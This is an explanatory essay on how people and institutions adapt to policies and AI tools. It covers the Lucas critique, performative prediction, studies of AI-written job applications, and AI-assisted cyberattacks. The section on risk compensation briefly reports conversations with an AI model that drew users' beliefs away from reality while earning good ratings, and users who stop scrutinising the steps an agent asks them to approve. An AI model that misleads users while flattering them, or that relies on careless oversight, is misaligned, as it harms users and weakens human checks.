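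A different objection is that few policy changes are big enough for the critique to apply. Christopher Sims argued that most decisions are moves within a regime people already understand. In the version he developed with Tao Zha, and Zha with Eric Leeper, past estimates remain usable if a change is so modest that the public would take a long time to notice it (*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, 2026). This seems right for a central bank that raises interest rates a little more than usual. But Lucas had partly answered this objection in 1976. People react at once to some changes, such as a tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. If they react slowly, the harm still comes, but after the period the evaluation covers.

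The strongest objection to Lucas's remedy is that "deep" quantities may not be invariant either. Economists responded to the critique by building models from households' preferences and firms' technology. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, a Bank of Spain paper, Hurtado examined such models and found that most of their parameters drifted. The usual explanation is that the models leave things out. If families can't borrow, for example, a model without that restriction may treat them as impatient because they save so little. Once a bank opens, they will appear to have become more patient, though their preferences haven't changed. According to *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a blog post, such estimates are valid only if the economy was actually in the equilibrium the model assumes.

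The evidence supports a modest version of the critique. A new policy can change people's rules of behavior, and is more likely to do so the more noticeable it is and the more they gain by adjusting. Building a model on preferences doesn't remove this risk, and a model's accuracy through past policy changes is only weak evidence that it will stay accurate after a larger one.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

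A published forecast can change behavior just as a policy can. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, according to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast can allow for its own effect. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if the polls predicted zero, and each predicted percentage point lowers her share by 0.2 points because supporters stay home. A forecast of 50% then comes true, since 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 50. A forecast that comes true in this way always exists if the outcome changes without jumps as the prediction changes.

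Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this to machine learning. They write θ for the settings of a prediction model and *D*(θ) for the data that people generate once an organization uses it. The function *D* is the *distribution map*. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a smaller error on the data that the other model would itself produce:

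Stable: θₛ minimizes Error(θ, *D*(θₛ))

Optimal: θₒ minimizes Error(θ, *D*(θ))

One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would default at equal interest rates, and each percentage point by which the bank's prediction differs from 50% moves the actual rate 0.2 points in the same direction. (The numbers are invented, but the formula is the one Perdomo and colleagues use for a biased coin.)

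| Model | Predicted defaults, A and B | Actual defaults, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old data | 60% and 40% | 62% and 38% |
| Retrained once | 62% and 38% | 62.4% and 37.6% |
| Stable | 62.5% and 37.5% | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| Optimal | 66.7% and 33.3% | 63.3% and 36.7% |

Repeated retraining leads to the stable model, whose predictions come true. The optimal model overstates the difference between the groups, yet its average squared error is slightly smaller. By charging group A still more, the bank pushes more people in that group into default, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering* and distinguish it from *learning*, which means fitting the data as they already are. The distinction resembles the one between direct effects and responses, because learning reduces error while people's behavior stays fixed and steering reduces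 it by changing that behavior.

Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how far the data move when the model's settings change. The other two numbers describe the error measure: γ is how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from their best values, and β is how strongly a change in the data affects the direction in which training pushes them. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example, each round removes 80% of the remaining distance. If people overreact, the process can go back and forth forever. A traffic app that predicts a jam on one road may send every driver to another, so the first road is clear, and after retraining the app sends them all back.

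The theory assumes that *D* stays fixed, so that using the same model twice produces the same behavior. Borrowers who gradually work out what the bank looks for would violate that assumption. A stable model can also do harm. In the table, 2.5% more of group A default than would have at equal interest rates, and the bank would find nothing in later data to suggest that its predictions were wrong.

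*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a large family of continuously learning algorithms reach a form of stability without the condition on ε. However, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds for a random mixture of models, and that an organization may have to deploy a great many models, each making decisions about real people, to reach stability.

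*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that retraining can settle even when feedback is strong, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. For example, suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes on its merits, and each predicted minute leads the platform to promote it enough to add 1.5 minutes of viewing. Starting from a prediction of zero, ordinary retraining predicts 10 minutes, then 25, then 47.5, and so on without limit. If a penalty on large predictions halves each one, retraining instead predicts 5 minutes, then 8.75, and eventually settles at 20. People then watch for 40 minutes, twice the forecast, but the platform would still rank its videos correctly by merit.

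Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from two rounds of retraining. The predictions rose by 5 and then by 3.75, a ratio of 0.75, and doubling this to undo the penalty gives 1.5 for the feedback. An organization that kept its old models could do the same calculation, but it no longer works if people's response changes between rounds, which was Lucas's concern.

Accuracy isn't always a worthwhile aim. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions affect them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, the bank's stable model is accurate, but it bankrupts people who would have repaid at a lower rate.

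### What could stay the same when AI arrives

Forecasts of AI's effects on work face the same difficulty. According to Lee (2026), in *Position*, economists' estimates depend on conditions already observed and are hard to extend when tasks and occupations themselves are changing. Experiments in customer support or programming give good estimates of how much faster people work with AI today, but they are of limited use for predicting how AI will spread or affect wages. Companies also adopt AI first where they expect the largest gains, so the gains of early users are a poor guide to those of later ones.

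The best candidates for policy-invariant quantities describe the technology. A given version of a triage tool makes the same number of errors on a fixed set of past cases whatever nurses think of it. But its error rate in use can change if the mix of patients changes, and the next version may make a different number of errors on the same cases. People's basic aims are probably fairly stable too. Patients want to be seen sooner, and employers want to hire productive people. The ways people pursue those aims are much less stable. Nurses can change how often they override a recommendation, and employers can stop relying on cover letters once AI writes them.

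Forecasters therefore face a trade-off, because the quantities most likely to stay the same are the furthest from the harms that an assessment is supposed to predict. Those harms also depend on habits such as nurses' checking. Sims's defense of past data applies to a minor update that users will hardly notice, but not to a hospital's first AI system, which everyone notices and for which there is no past behavior to study. Lucas made the same point about the US investment tax credit of 1962, which was so new that economists could hardly tell what rule firms thought the government was following.

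### Simulated populations

Some researchers hope to avoid relying on past data by simulating people with language models. They give each copy of a model a description of a person, put the copies in a situation nobody has faced, and record what they do. Lee describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers' decisions about whether to work, which its creators compared with census and labor statistics. The approach has one advantage over an equation with a fixed θ, which is that a simulated robber can change plans after reading that the guards have left Fort Knox, because the model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people reason about incentives.

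Real people might not make the same change. A match with today's census shows only that a simulation reproduces behavior under today's policies, which the models Lucas criticized could also do. Lee warns that simulated behavior may reflect the language model's biases and depend on how researchers word the descriptions. Lee regards the method as a complement to existing ones, useful mainly for generating and testing hypotheses.

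*LLM Economist* (2025) uses simulated workers to design income taxes. It argues that regular votes on who sets the taxes mitigate the Lucas critique, because the rules can then evolve with the economy. The votes make the simulation more realistic, since real voters can replace a government. But the critique concerns how people respond to a rule, and letting the rule change inside the simulation doesn't show that the simulated workers respond to it as real ones would.

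The checks that researchers do make are often weak. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites a review in which 15 of 35 studies of simulated agents relied entirely on subjective judgments of whether the behavior looked right. It also cites evidence that groups of simulated agents drift toward consensus, which would hide the conflicts that often decide what happens to a policy. In its own simulation of a US program to give researchers access to AI resources, the agents representing Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership, whereas the real companies made separate commitments to the government's program.

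Simulations may be more useful for modest questions. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, found that they are most likely to be worth the effort when planners can observe the ordinary situation repeatedly, realistically change something about it, and discuss the results in practical terms. An evacuation drill meets those conditions, but the effect of a new technology on a whole profession doesn't, because planners have no recurring situation to compare the simulation with.

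A convincing test would record a simulation's forecast before a policy changed and compare it with what people then did. Testing on past changes is easier but can overstate the model's accuracy, because its training data may describe the outcome. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation. The forecasts for past periods were about as good as standard ones, but the real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date.

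### Transformers trained on economic data

Researchers could also train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, directly on economic data to learn how behavior depends on policy. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) trained one on a mixture of real data and millions of artificial histories from an economic model, and used it to forecast the economy through 2025. Good forecasts would not show that the transformer had learned how behavior depends on policy, because the models Lucas criticized also forecast well.

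In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, the economics blogger arpitrage and the economist Alex Imas tested how well a transformer could forecast an economy after a change of policy. They trained it on data generated from a standard textbook model of the economy, then used it to forecast a version of that economy with settings that were not in its training data. Its short-term forecasts were very close. After a sudden shock, such as an unexpected change in interest rates, it usually got the initial direction and rough size of the effect right, but it got the path wrong, with swings that were too large and sometimes in the wrong direction. An older statistical method of the kind Lucas criticized had a forecasting error about ten times as large as the transformer's.

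That comparison gave the transformer an advantage, because it received the economy's settings and the random shocks as inputs. In a second experiment without those inputs, it still forecast better than another standard method, but this tested forecasting, not the response to a new policy. Arpitrage and Imas concluded that transformers weaken the critique in practice but that the critique "does still bind".

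Their test was also easier than reality because the artificial economy followed the same equations throughout, and a simulation can supply data from as many policy regimes as researchers like. History contains only a few regimes, and none in which most workers had an AI system that could do much of their job.

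## AI-written job applications: both effects in one market

Freelancer.com is an online market where employers post short jobs, such as building a website, and freelancers apply with a price and a cover letter. On April 19, 2023, the platform launched a tool that writes the letter with one click. In two large job categories, workers with access to the tool sent 85% of all applications. The platform records every application, message and hire, so economists could study both how the tool changed the letters and how employers responded.

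### Why the effort of writing can inform employers

Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they may learn something about it from what she is willing to do to get the job. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea, called *costly signaling*, in 1973. Suppose a letter written for a particular job raises a programmer's chance of getting it by 5 percentage points, and the job would leave her $60 better off. The letter is then worth $3 to her. If writing it takes $2 worth of an able programmer's time but $5 worth of a weaker programmer's, because the weaker one has to work harder to understand the task, only the able programmer will write it. Employers who favor applicants who send such letters will therefore tend to hire able people, even if the letters contain no useful information.

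If a tool writes the letter for free, both programmers will send one, and employers can no longer learn anything from the letters. Once employers notice this, they have no reason to favor such letters. The able programmer loses her advantage even if she still writes her own, because employers can't tell that she did.

Cover letters on Freelancer.com seem to have worked as signals before ChatGPT. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs from 2021 to 2024, using a language model to grade how well each letter fitted the job and click records to time how long workers spent reading the post and writing. Before ChatGPT, they spent a minute and a half on average. Workers who spent longer wrote more customized letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star review. A letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's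 chances of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, when the average was $149. After the platform introduced its AI writing tool, workers who used it had slightly lower-scoring letters when they spent more time on an application. A better score also no longer predicted a good review.

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) contrasts the signaling view with a "clarity view", in which a well-written résumé makes it easier to see what an applicant can do. If clarity is the main reason good writing helps applicants, writing tools should help employers choose.

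### What the tool did for its users

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) analyzed 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023 for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. Only workers who paid for a membership of at least $8.95 a month got the AI writing tool. The platform hadn't announced it in advance, and employers couldn't see who used it. About 65% of workers with access tried it, and they used it for roughly one in six of all letters on the market.

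Cui and colleagues measured how closely a letter was tailored to a job by scoring the overlap between its distinctive words and those in the job post, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared how letters changed for 3,853 workers with access to the tool and 14,395 without it. Comparing changes removes any lasting differences between the groups, which matters because workers with access sent about nine times as many applications per active week. But the researchers had to assume that both groups would have changed alike without the tool. They also had to assume that the effect of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, had settled by then.

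Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, counting the many letters that workers with access still wrote without it. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters had been the most generic gained the most, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on.

The effect on workers' prospects is much less certain. Access raised the chance of a *callback*, a private message from the employer, by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2% of the earlier rate. The estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard, but plausible differences in the two groups' trends could account for it, and Cui and colleagues call it only suggestive.

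The estimated gain in callbacks is also larger than the better letters can explain. Before the launch, a 0.1 higher tailoring score was associated with 0.37 points more callbacks. Access to the tool raised tailoring by about 0.02, which would predict a gain of only 0.08 points. The tool may have helped in other ways, for example by improving workers' English, or the estimate may be too high, since its uncertainty range runs from almost zero to about 0.75 points.

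### How employers responded

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers relied more on workers' records. The platform calculates a reputation score from past work and reviews, and the score's link with callbacks grew by 22%, although its link with offers didn't change.

If employers had kept their old rule, better letters would have kept earning callbacks at the old rate. A weaker link between tailoring and callbacks therefore suggests that the rule changed, but there are other possible explanations. Employers may have only ever rewarded tailoring up to a certain point, and the tool may have pushed most letters past it. Cui and colleagues checked this and found that employers rewarded tailoring less at every level. Another possibility is that AI-written letters repeat the words of the job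 post without showing any understanding of it. Employers could then judge letters as before, and a measure based on shared words would not capture the difference.

This second explanation can't easily account for letters written without the tool. Their link with callbacks fell by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some workers who didn't use the tool must have used ChatGPT, so 36% may overstate how far employers came to distrust letters that people wrote themselves. Employers who had hired on the platform before the launch also cut their reliance on tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for those who hadn't, as one would expect if people who knew the old letters noticed the change sooner.

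It is harder to say how much of the response the platform's tool caused, because all the employers were in the same market and the tool left no group unaffected. The drop came in the first month after the launch, but in Galdin and Silbert's longer series, the decline began soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Before ChatGPT, applicants whose letters were about one standard deviation better were 30 to 40% more likely to be hired. After the platform launched its own tool, the figure fell to about 10%. General-purpose AI probably started the change, and the tool sped it up.

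### What it cost people who didn't use it

Workers without the tool could lose in two ways. The first is competition, as in the French job-counseling program. Suppose the total number of callbacks stayed the same, and access raised a worker's chances of getting one by 5.2% relative to a similar worker without it. Since workers with access sent 85% of applications, they would mostly have been competing with one another. Their chances would have risen by only 0.8%, while everyone else's would have fallen by 4.4%.

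Cui and colleagues' comparison can't detect such losses. They write *Y*(*d*, *m*) for a worker's outcome, where *d* is 1 if she has the tool and 0 if not, and *m* is the state of the market, *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it. Their estimate is the sum of two parts:

*E*[*Y*(1, *m*₁) − *Y*(0, *m*₁)] + (spillover on workers with access − spillover on workers without)

The first part, averaged over workers with access, is a direct effect with employers' habits held at their new level. If the change in the market hurts both groups equally, the second part is zero and the estimate omits the loss, however large it is. In the example above, both groups lose 4.4% to competition, but the comparison still gives a gain of 5.2%.

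Workers can also lose because employers adapt. Before the launch, a worker who tailored her own letter one standard deviation more closely would have raised her callback rate by about half a percentage point. After the launch, the same tailoring, done without the tool, would have raised it by about a third of a point. Employers' greater reliance on reputation may also hurt newcomers, who have no reviews yet, though Cui and colleagues didn't measure how much.

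| Effect | Finding on Freelancer.com | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on users | Letters 0.16 standard deviations more tailored | Good |
| Direct effect on users | Callbacks up 5.2% | Weak |
| Direct spillover through competition | Possible loss of callbacks for others | Not measured |
| Employers' adaptation | Link with tailoring down 52%, with reputation up 22% | Good on the change, weaker on its cause |
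| Spillover caused by that adaptation | Link with tailoring down 36% for letters written without the tool | Moderate, since some may have involved ChatGPT |
| Total effect on the market | No visible change in hiring, completed jobs or pay | Before-and-after comparison over five months |

### A simulated market without letters

The number of hires can stay the same while employers hire less able people. Nobody can observe ability directly, so Galdin and Silbert estimated it with a *structural model*, a set of equations for how workers and employers make decisions. They fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT.

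In the model, each worker has an ability *a* and a cost *c*, the lowest payment she would accept for the job. She chooses a price *b* and an amount of writing effort *e* to make this as large as possible:

*P*(*b*, *e*) × (*b* − *c*) − *C*(*e*, *a*)

*P* is her chance of being hired, and *C* is the cost of her effort, which is lower for more able workers. Employers weigh her price, observable traits such as her reputation and country, and the ability they infer from her letter.

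Galdin and Silbert could see nearly everything employers saw, so they could estimate *P* from actual hiring decisions. They then worked backward from each worker's choices to her cost, *c*. Suppose a worker who asks $100 has a 5% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points. Asking for one more dollar would gain her 5 cents on average and lose her 0.1% of (100 − *c*). If $100 is her best price, the gain and loss must be equal, so her cost is $50.

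The researchers inferred her ability from her effort in the same way. If another minute of writing would raise her chance by 0.4 percentage points, it would be worth 20 cents. If she stops there, another minute must cost her 20 cents. Someone with as much to gain who stops sooner must find writing harder, which in the model means he is less able. After estimating everyone's ability, the researchers calculated how much employers could learn from letters and how much they would pay for ability. Employers would pay about $52 for one standard deviation more ability.

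They then simulated the same market with no letters. Workers could compete only on price, and employers knew only the average ability of workers with similar visible characteristics.

| Outcome | Change without letters |
|---|---|
| How often employers hire the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| How often they hire the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning price | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
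| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | Less than +1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Workers' surplus is what they earn beyond the least they would accept, minus the cost of writing applications. It falls even though that cost disappears, because pay drops and employers fill fewer jobs. Employers hire less able workers but pay them less, so they are about as well off as before. An assessor who looked only at employers would conclude that little had changed.

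More able workers suffer partly because they tend to have higher costs, so they can't win jobs by cutting prices. Among the most able fifth, the chances of being hired fall by 24% for those with the highest costs. Reputation and other visible characteristics help them little, because these explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

"Ability" here means whatever makes someone willing to spend time on an application. The five-star reviews suggest that it is related to good work, but a capable worker who is busy would count as less able. The estimates also imply that more than a quarter of workers would pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to workers wanting reviews that will bring them later jobs. The model leaves out this motive, which is a serious omission because employers turned to reputation when letters lost their value.

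### Why the simulation and the rollout differ

The two studies hardly conflict on hiring. In the simulation, the share of jobs filled falls from 40.9% to 40.2%, a drop that would be hard to see in Cui and colleagues' graphs of the actual market. The results differ more on pay, with the simulated winning price falling by 5% while actual prices stayed level.

One reason is that the simulation removes letters completely, whereas employers on the platform still gave tailoring about half its earlier weight when choosing whom to contact. Employers could also message applicants before deciding, which the model doesn't include. The rollout data cover only five months, which may have been too short for employers to change how they hire or for workers to change what they charge.

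Galdin and Silbert's own data cover a longer period and show changes closer to the simulated ones. The average winning price fell from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 afterward, and the share of jobs filled fell by 3%. But much else changed too, so these figures don't test the model. AI can also write code, so it may have changed both what employers needed and what freelancers could do for a given price. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the simulation holds it constant.

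Neither study can confirm the simulation's most important result, the shift toward less able workers. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs completed, which makes a collapse in quality unlikely. But a less able programmer can still complete a job while doing it less well.

AI-written applications may do more harm in other markets. Freelancer.com shows employers each worker's reviews and limits how many applications a worker can send each month. As Cui and colleagues point out, first-time job seekers and college applicants may have no comparable record. Where the number of applications isn't limited, AI could also leave employers with more than they can read.

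### Other studies and the responses they allowed

Van Inwegen and colleagues tested an earlier kind of writing help. In June and July 2021, before ChatGPT existed, an online labor market gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers automatic suggestions on spelling, grammar and style while they wrote their profiles, which serve as résumés. Those offered the help were 8% more likely to be hired in their first month, a gain of a quarter of a percentage point over the roughly 3% of others who were hired.

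Employers also rated the two groups' work almost identically, at about 8.84 out of 10. The researchers took this as evidence for the clarity view, because employers who had hired people on a false signal should have been disappointed. The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because only about 7 in every 100 hires in the treated group were extra. If employers had rated those workers a full point lower, the group's average would have dropped by 0.07, well within its uncertainty range of 8.74 to 8.94. The researchers calculate that they would probably have detected a much smaller difference.

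The result is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's because the two tools changed different things. Correcting a résumé once doesn't reduce the effort of showing interest in each new job. Galdin and Silbert also found that employers valued customized letters, while general writing quality made no measurable difference.

Employers can use AI too. Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emma Wiles and John Horton of an AI tool that helped employers write job posts on a similar platform. Employers posted more jobs, but matches did not increase. An evaluator who counted only posts would have overestimated the tool's usefulness.

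In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) tested how readers judge AI-assisted writing. They recruited 343 people to write job applications or business pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with relevant experience, who knew which texts involved ChatGPT, judged whether the writers were experts.

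Cowgill and colleagues report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4 to 9%. The evidence that readers made more mistakes is weaker than the evidence that they became less certain, because the average squared error hardly changed (0.31 against 0.30). Readers also said they would pay 6 to 9% more for better information, such as a background check, though they didn't have to spend any money.

ChatGPT made screening more accurate for writers from countries where English isn't a main language, because it improved experts' texts more than non-experts' and so widened the gap between them. Whether easier writing destroys a signal of expertise therefore depends on whose writing improves most.

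These studies measured different effects partly because different people were able to respond.

| Study | Who could respond | What couldn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Van Inwegen and colleagues | Employers, choosing among applicants as usual | Jobseekers' strategies and employers' trust in résumés, since neither knew of the help |
| Cowgill and colleagues | Readers, who knew about ChatGPT | Competition for jobs and actual hiring |
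| Cui and colleagues | Everyone on the platform | Anything that takes longer than five months |
| Galdin and Silbert (simulation) | Workers, through their prices, and employers, through whom they hire | The number of jobs and applicants, and how employers screen |

Wiles and Horton's study let employers post more jobs and freelancers decide whether to apply, so its count of matches includes both responses.

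### What a trial of the tool alone would have shown

Suppose Freelancer.com had first tested its tool on a thousand randomly chosen workers. Employers would have seen too few AI-written letters to notice, and would have kept rewarding tailoring as before. In that case, the extra tailoring from using the tool would raise a letter's chance of a callback by about 0.65 percentage points, a relative gain of nearly 9%. Employers rewarded tailoring less after the launch, so the same extra tailoring would then raise it by about 0.31 points, or 4%. The trial would have accurately estimated the tool's direct effect before employers adapted, but that estimate would have been about twice the effect after they adapted.

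Even the lower figure depends on competitors' letters staying the same. As with the apartment assistant, the gain could disappear if everyone had the tool. The trial also couldn't have shown the loss to workers who write their own letters, or employers starting to rely more on reputation, because neither would have happened yet.

Asking the trial's participants whether the tool helped them would not have revealed the problem either, because it probably did help them. The platform could have tested how employers would respond before a full launch by giving the tool to all workers in some job categories and none in others, then comparing how employers in each group chose whom to contact.

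## How users, attackers and institutions adapt to AI

Responses to AI often help some people and harm others. For example, when employers on Freelancer.com stopped trusting cover letters, they protected themselves from AI-written ones but hurt workers who still wrote their own. Some responses begin before the AI has done any damage, and some last after the AI is gone. Each of these patterns can mislead an assessor in a different way.

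| What the response does | Example | How it can mislead an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Offsets harm | Engineers learn to cross-check an AI's summaries | The AI looks safer than it is |
| Adds to harm | Criminals use AI to attack more targets | Tests of the AI alone don't show the extra attacks |
| Anticipates harm | Websites close before anyone attacks them | Costs appear although the feared harm hasn't happened |
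| Makes harm hard to reverse | Employers stop training beginners | Switching the AI off doesn't bring the skills back |

A single response can do several of these things. For example, an employer who stops training beginners because AI may soon do their work is anticipating a change and may also make it hard to reverse.

### Risk compensation

People who feel better protected sometimes take more risks, which economists call *risk compensation*. Suppose a new device cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20%. If drivers then go faster and crash 25% more often, the same number of drivers die as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Pedestrians are worse off, because there are more crashes and the device doesn't protect them.

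The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that something like this had happened in the United States. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without legally required safety devices in cars, but Peltzman estimated that the rules hadn't reduced deaths at all. His analysis of deaths over time suggested that fewer people died in cars and more died on foot, although his comparison of states didn't show this.

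Later research doesn't support a complete offset as a general rule. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003, using data from across the United States, that seat belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully. Taxi drivers in Munich responded more strongly to antilock brakes. Drivers with the brakes crashed about as often as those without them, and observers riding as passengers noticed that the drivers with antilock brakes took corners more sharply. The responses may differ because drivers can feel better brakes working every day but don't notice a seat belt's benefit until a crash.

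If that is right, users are most likely to compensate when they can see that a safeguard works and they benefit from relying on it. AI tools often meet both conditions, as the triage tool did for the nurses who stopped checking.

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps and ask the user to approve some of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts spread because they save time and are usually harmless. They may also affect later AI systems, because developers train models partly on people's feedback, and careless approvals can reinforce behavior that a careful user would have rejected.

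### Skills that fade

A hospital can order nurses to start checking again tomorrow, but an order won't restore a skill they have lost. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less ready when it fails.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in 2025 at four Polish colonoscopy centers that had started using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centers adopted it and in 22.4% afterward. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could account for part of the drop.

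Even if AI caused the whole drop, the centers might still be better off. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 32% of patients when they use the AI (an invented figure). The centers would then find adenomas in a larger share of patients than before if doctors used the AI for more than five-eighths of patients. But if the AI stopped working altogether, the share would be smaller than if the centers had never had it.

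The evidence on general thinking skills is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite an early finding that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions, but that may only mean that people work less hard when a model does the writing. They also cite research on real conversations with the AI model Claude in which users' beliefs or actions drifted away from reality. Users rated those conversations favorably, so an assessor who relied on satisfaction surveys would miss the harm.

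### Workarounds that hide failures

Skilled users can make a faulty tool look good. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, applies a pattern that the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker described in workplaces that adopt complex, opaque technology:

1. The technology makes new things possible.
2. Managers expect more from the people who use it, and it brings new difficulties.
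3. Users develop workarounds so that they can meet the higher expectations.
4. The technology's designers didn't foresee the difficulties or the workarounds.
5. Something happens that the workarounds don't cover.
6. Because the workarounds had hidden the difficulties, people at a distance blame "human error".

In one of Allspaw's examples, a team uses AI to summarize alerts when an online service breaks down. The summaries sometimes omit the one odd detail that matters. Veteran engineers learn to check the original records, but they do this informally and get no extra time for it. Newer engineers have always had the AI and never learned enough about the service to notice what is missing.

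Suppose the AI leaves out a crucial detail in 5 of every 100 breakdowns and the veterans catch 4 of them. The company's records show only 1 failure, so the AI looks reliable. When the veterans retire, failures rise to 5 although the AI hasn't changed. An assessor with only the records would underestimate the AI's direct effect by 80%, and would probably blame the new staff for the increase.

Allspaw constructed these examples to show how the pattern could happen, so they aren't evidence of how common it is. Workarounds are also hard to count, because they exist partly to keep things looking normal. Assessors could ask experienced users which of the tool's outputs they never trust, or watch what happens when someone who doesn't know their workarounds uses the tool.

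### Attackers and defenders

Criminals, unlike nurses and engineers, adapt to AI by looking for ways to cause harm. Suppose breaking into a small company takes a criminal $2,000 worth of time and brings in $1,000 on average. Criminals then have little financial reason to attack the company, even if its security is poor. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50, the attack becomes profitable.

AI can help attackers break into their usual targets faster. Attackers adapt when they start attacking companies that were previously not worth the trouble, and this could do more harm than the extra speed. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers could now find and exploit, on a huge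 scale, weaknesses that organizations had tolerated for too long.

Defenders seem to have responded before attackers did. By late September 2026, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At the start of November, Horne said that developers of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation.

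Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many of the attackers were combining software that security teams had built to test their own defenses with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

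The two November statements can both be true. AI-assisted attacks can rise without a rise in attacks overall, because some criminals may have changed tools. Reports also take time to reach the agency. And the current tools are "noisy", meaning easy for defenders to detect, so officials may notice a larger share of these attacks than of others. The NCSC's report is good evidence that attackers have changed their methods, but it doesn't show how much additional damage they have done.

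David Chismon, an official at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses aren't yet reliable enough to run on their own. His reasoning seems sound. A criminal still has ten victims if an AI agent fails on 90 of 100 targets, but if a company's defensive agent wrongly shuts down its payment system once, the company may lose more than it would have lost in an attack.

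### Closing websites before an attack

In October 2026, fear of AI-assisted attacks caused visible damage before the attacks did. AI had helped find two critical flaws in PHP, the language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run programs on a website's server without logging in, and word of them leaked before a fix was ready. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reports on the flaws, includes advice to consider taking websites offline until their owners could install the fix, which came out on October 21.

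Many website owners took their sites offline. The News International's *Cybersecurity warning* (2026) reported that governments and agencies around the world had taken sites down, and TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* listed Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the affected sites.

Amazon traced one attempt to exploit the flaws back to October 17, four days before the fix. By October 26, researchers in the Dutch city of Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public reports of a successful attack on a real organization. Attacks had succeeded 35 times against a decoy that a researcher had deliberately made easier to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks had blamed the flaws for an attack on a European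 government agency, but withdrew the statement two days later because it couldn't confirm the link.

Much of the early cost therefore came from precaution, though nobody has published a total. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks can't settle that question, because the precautions may have prevented them.

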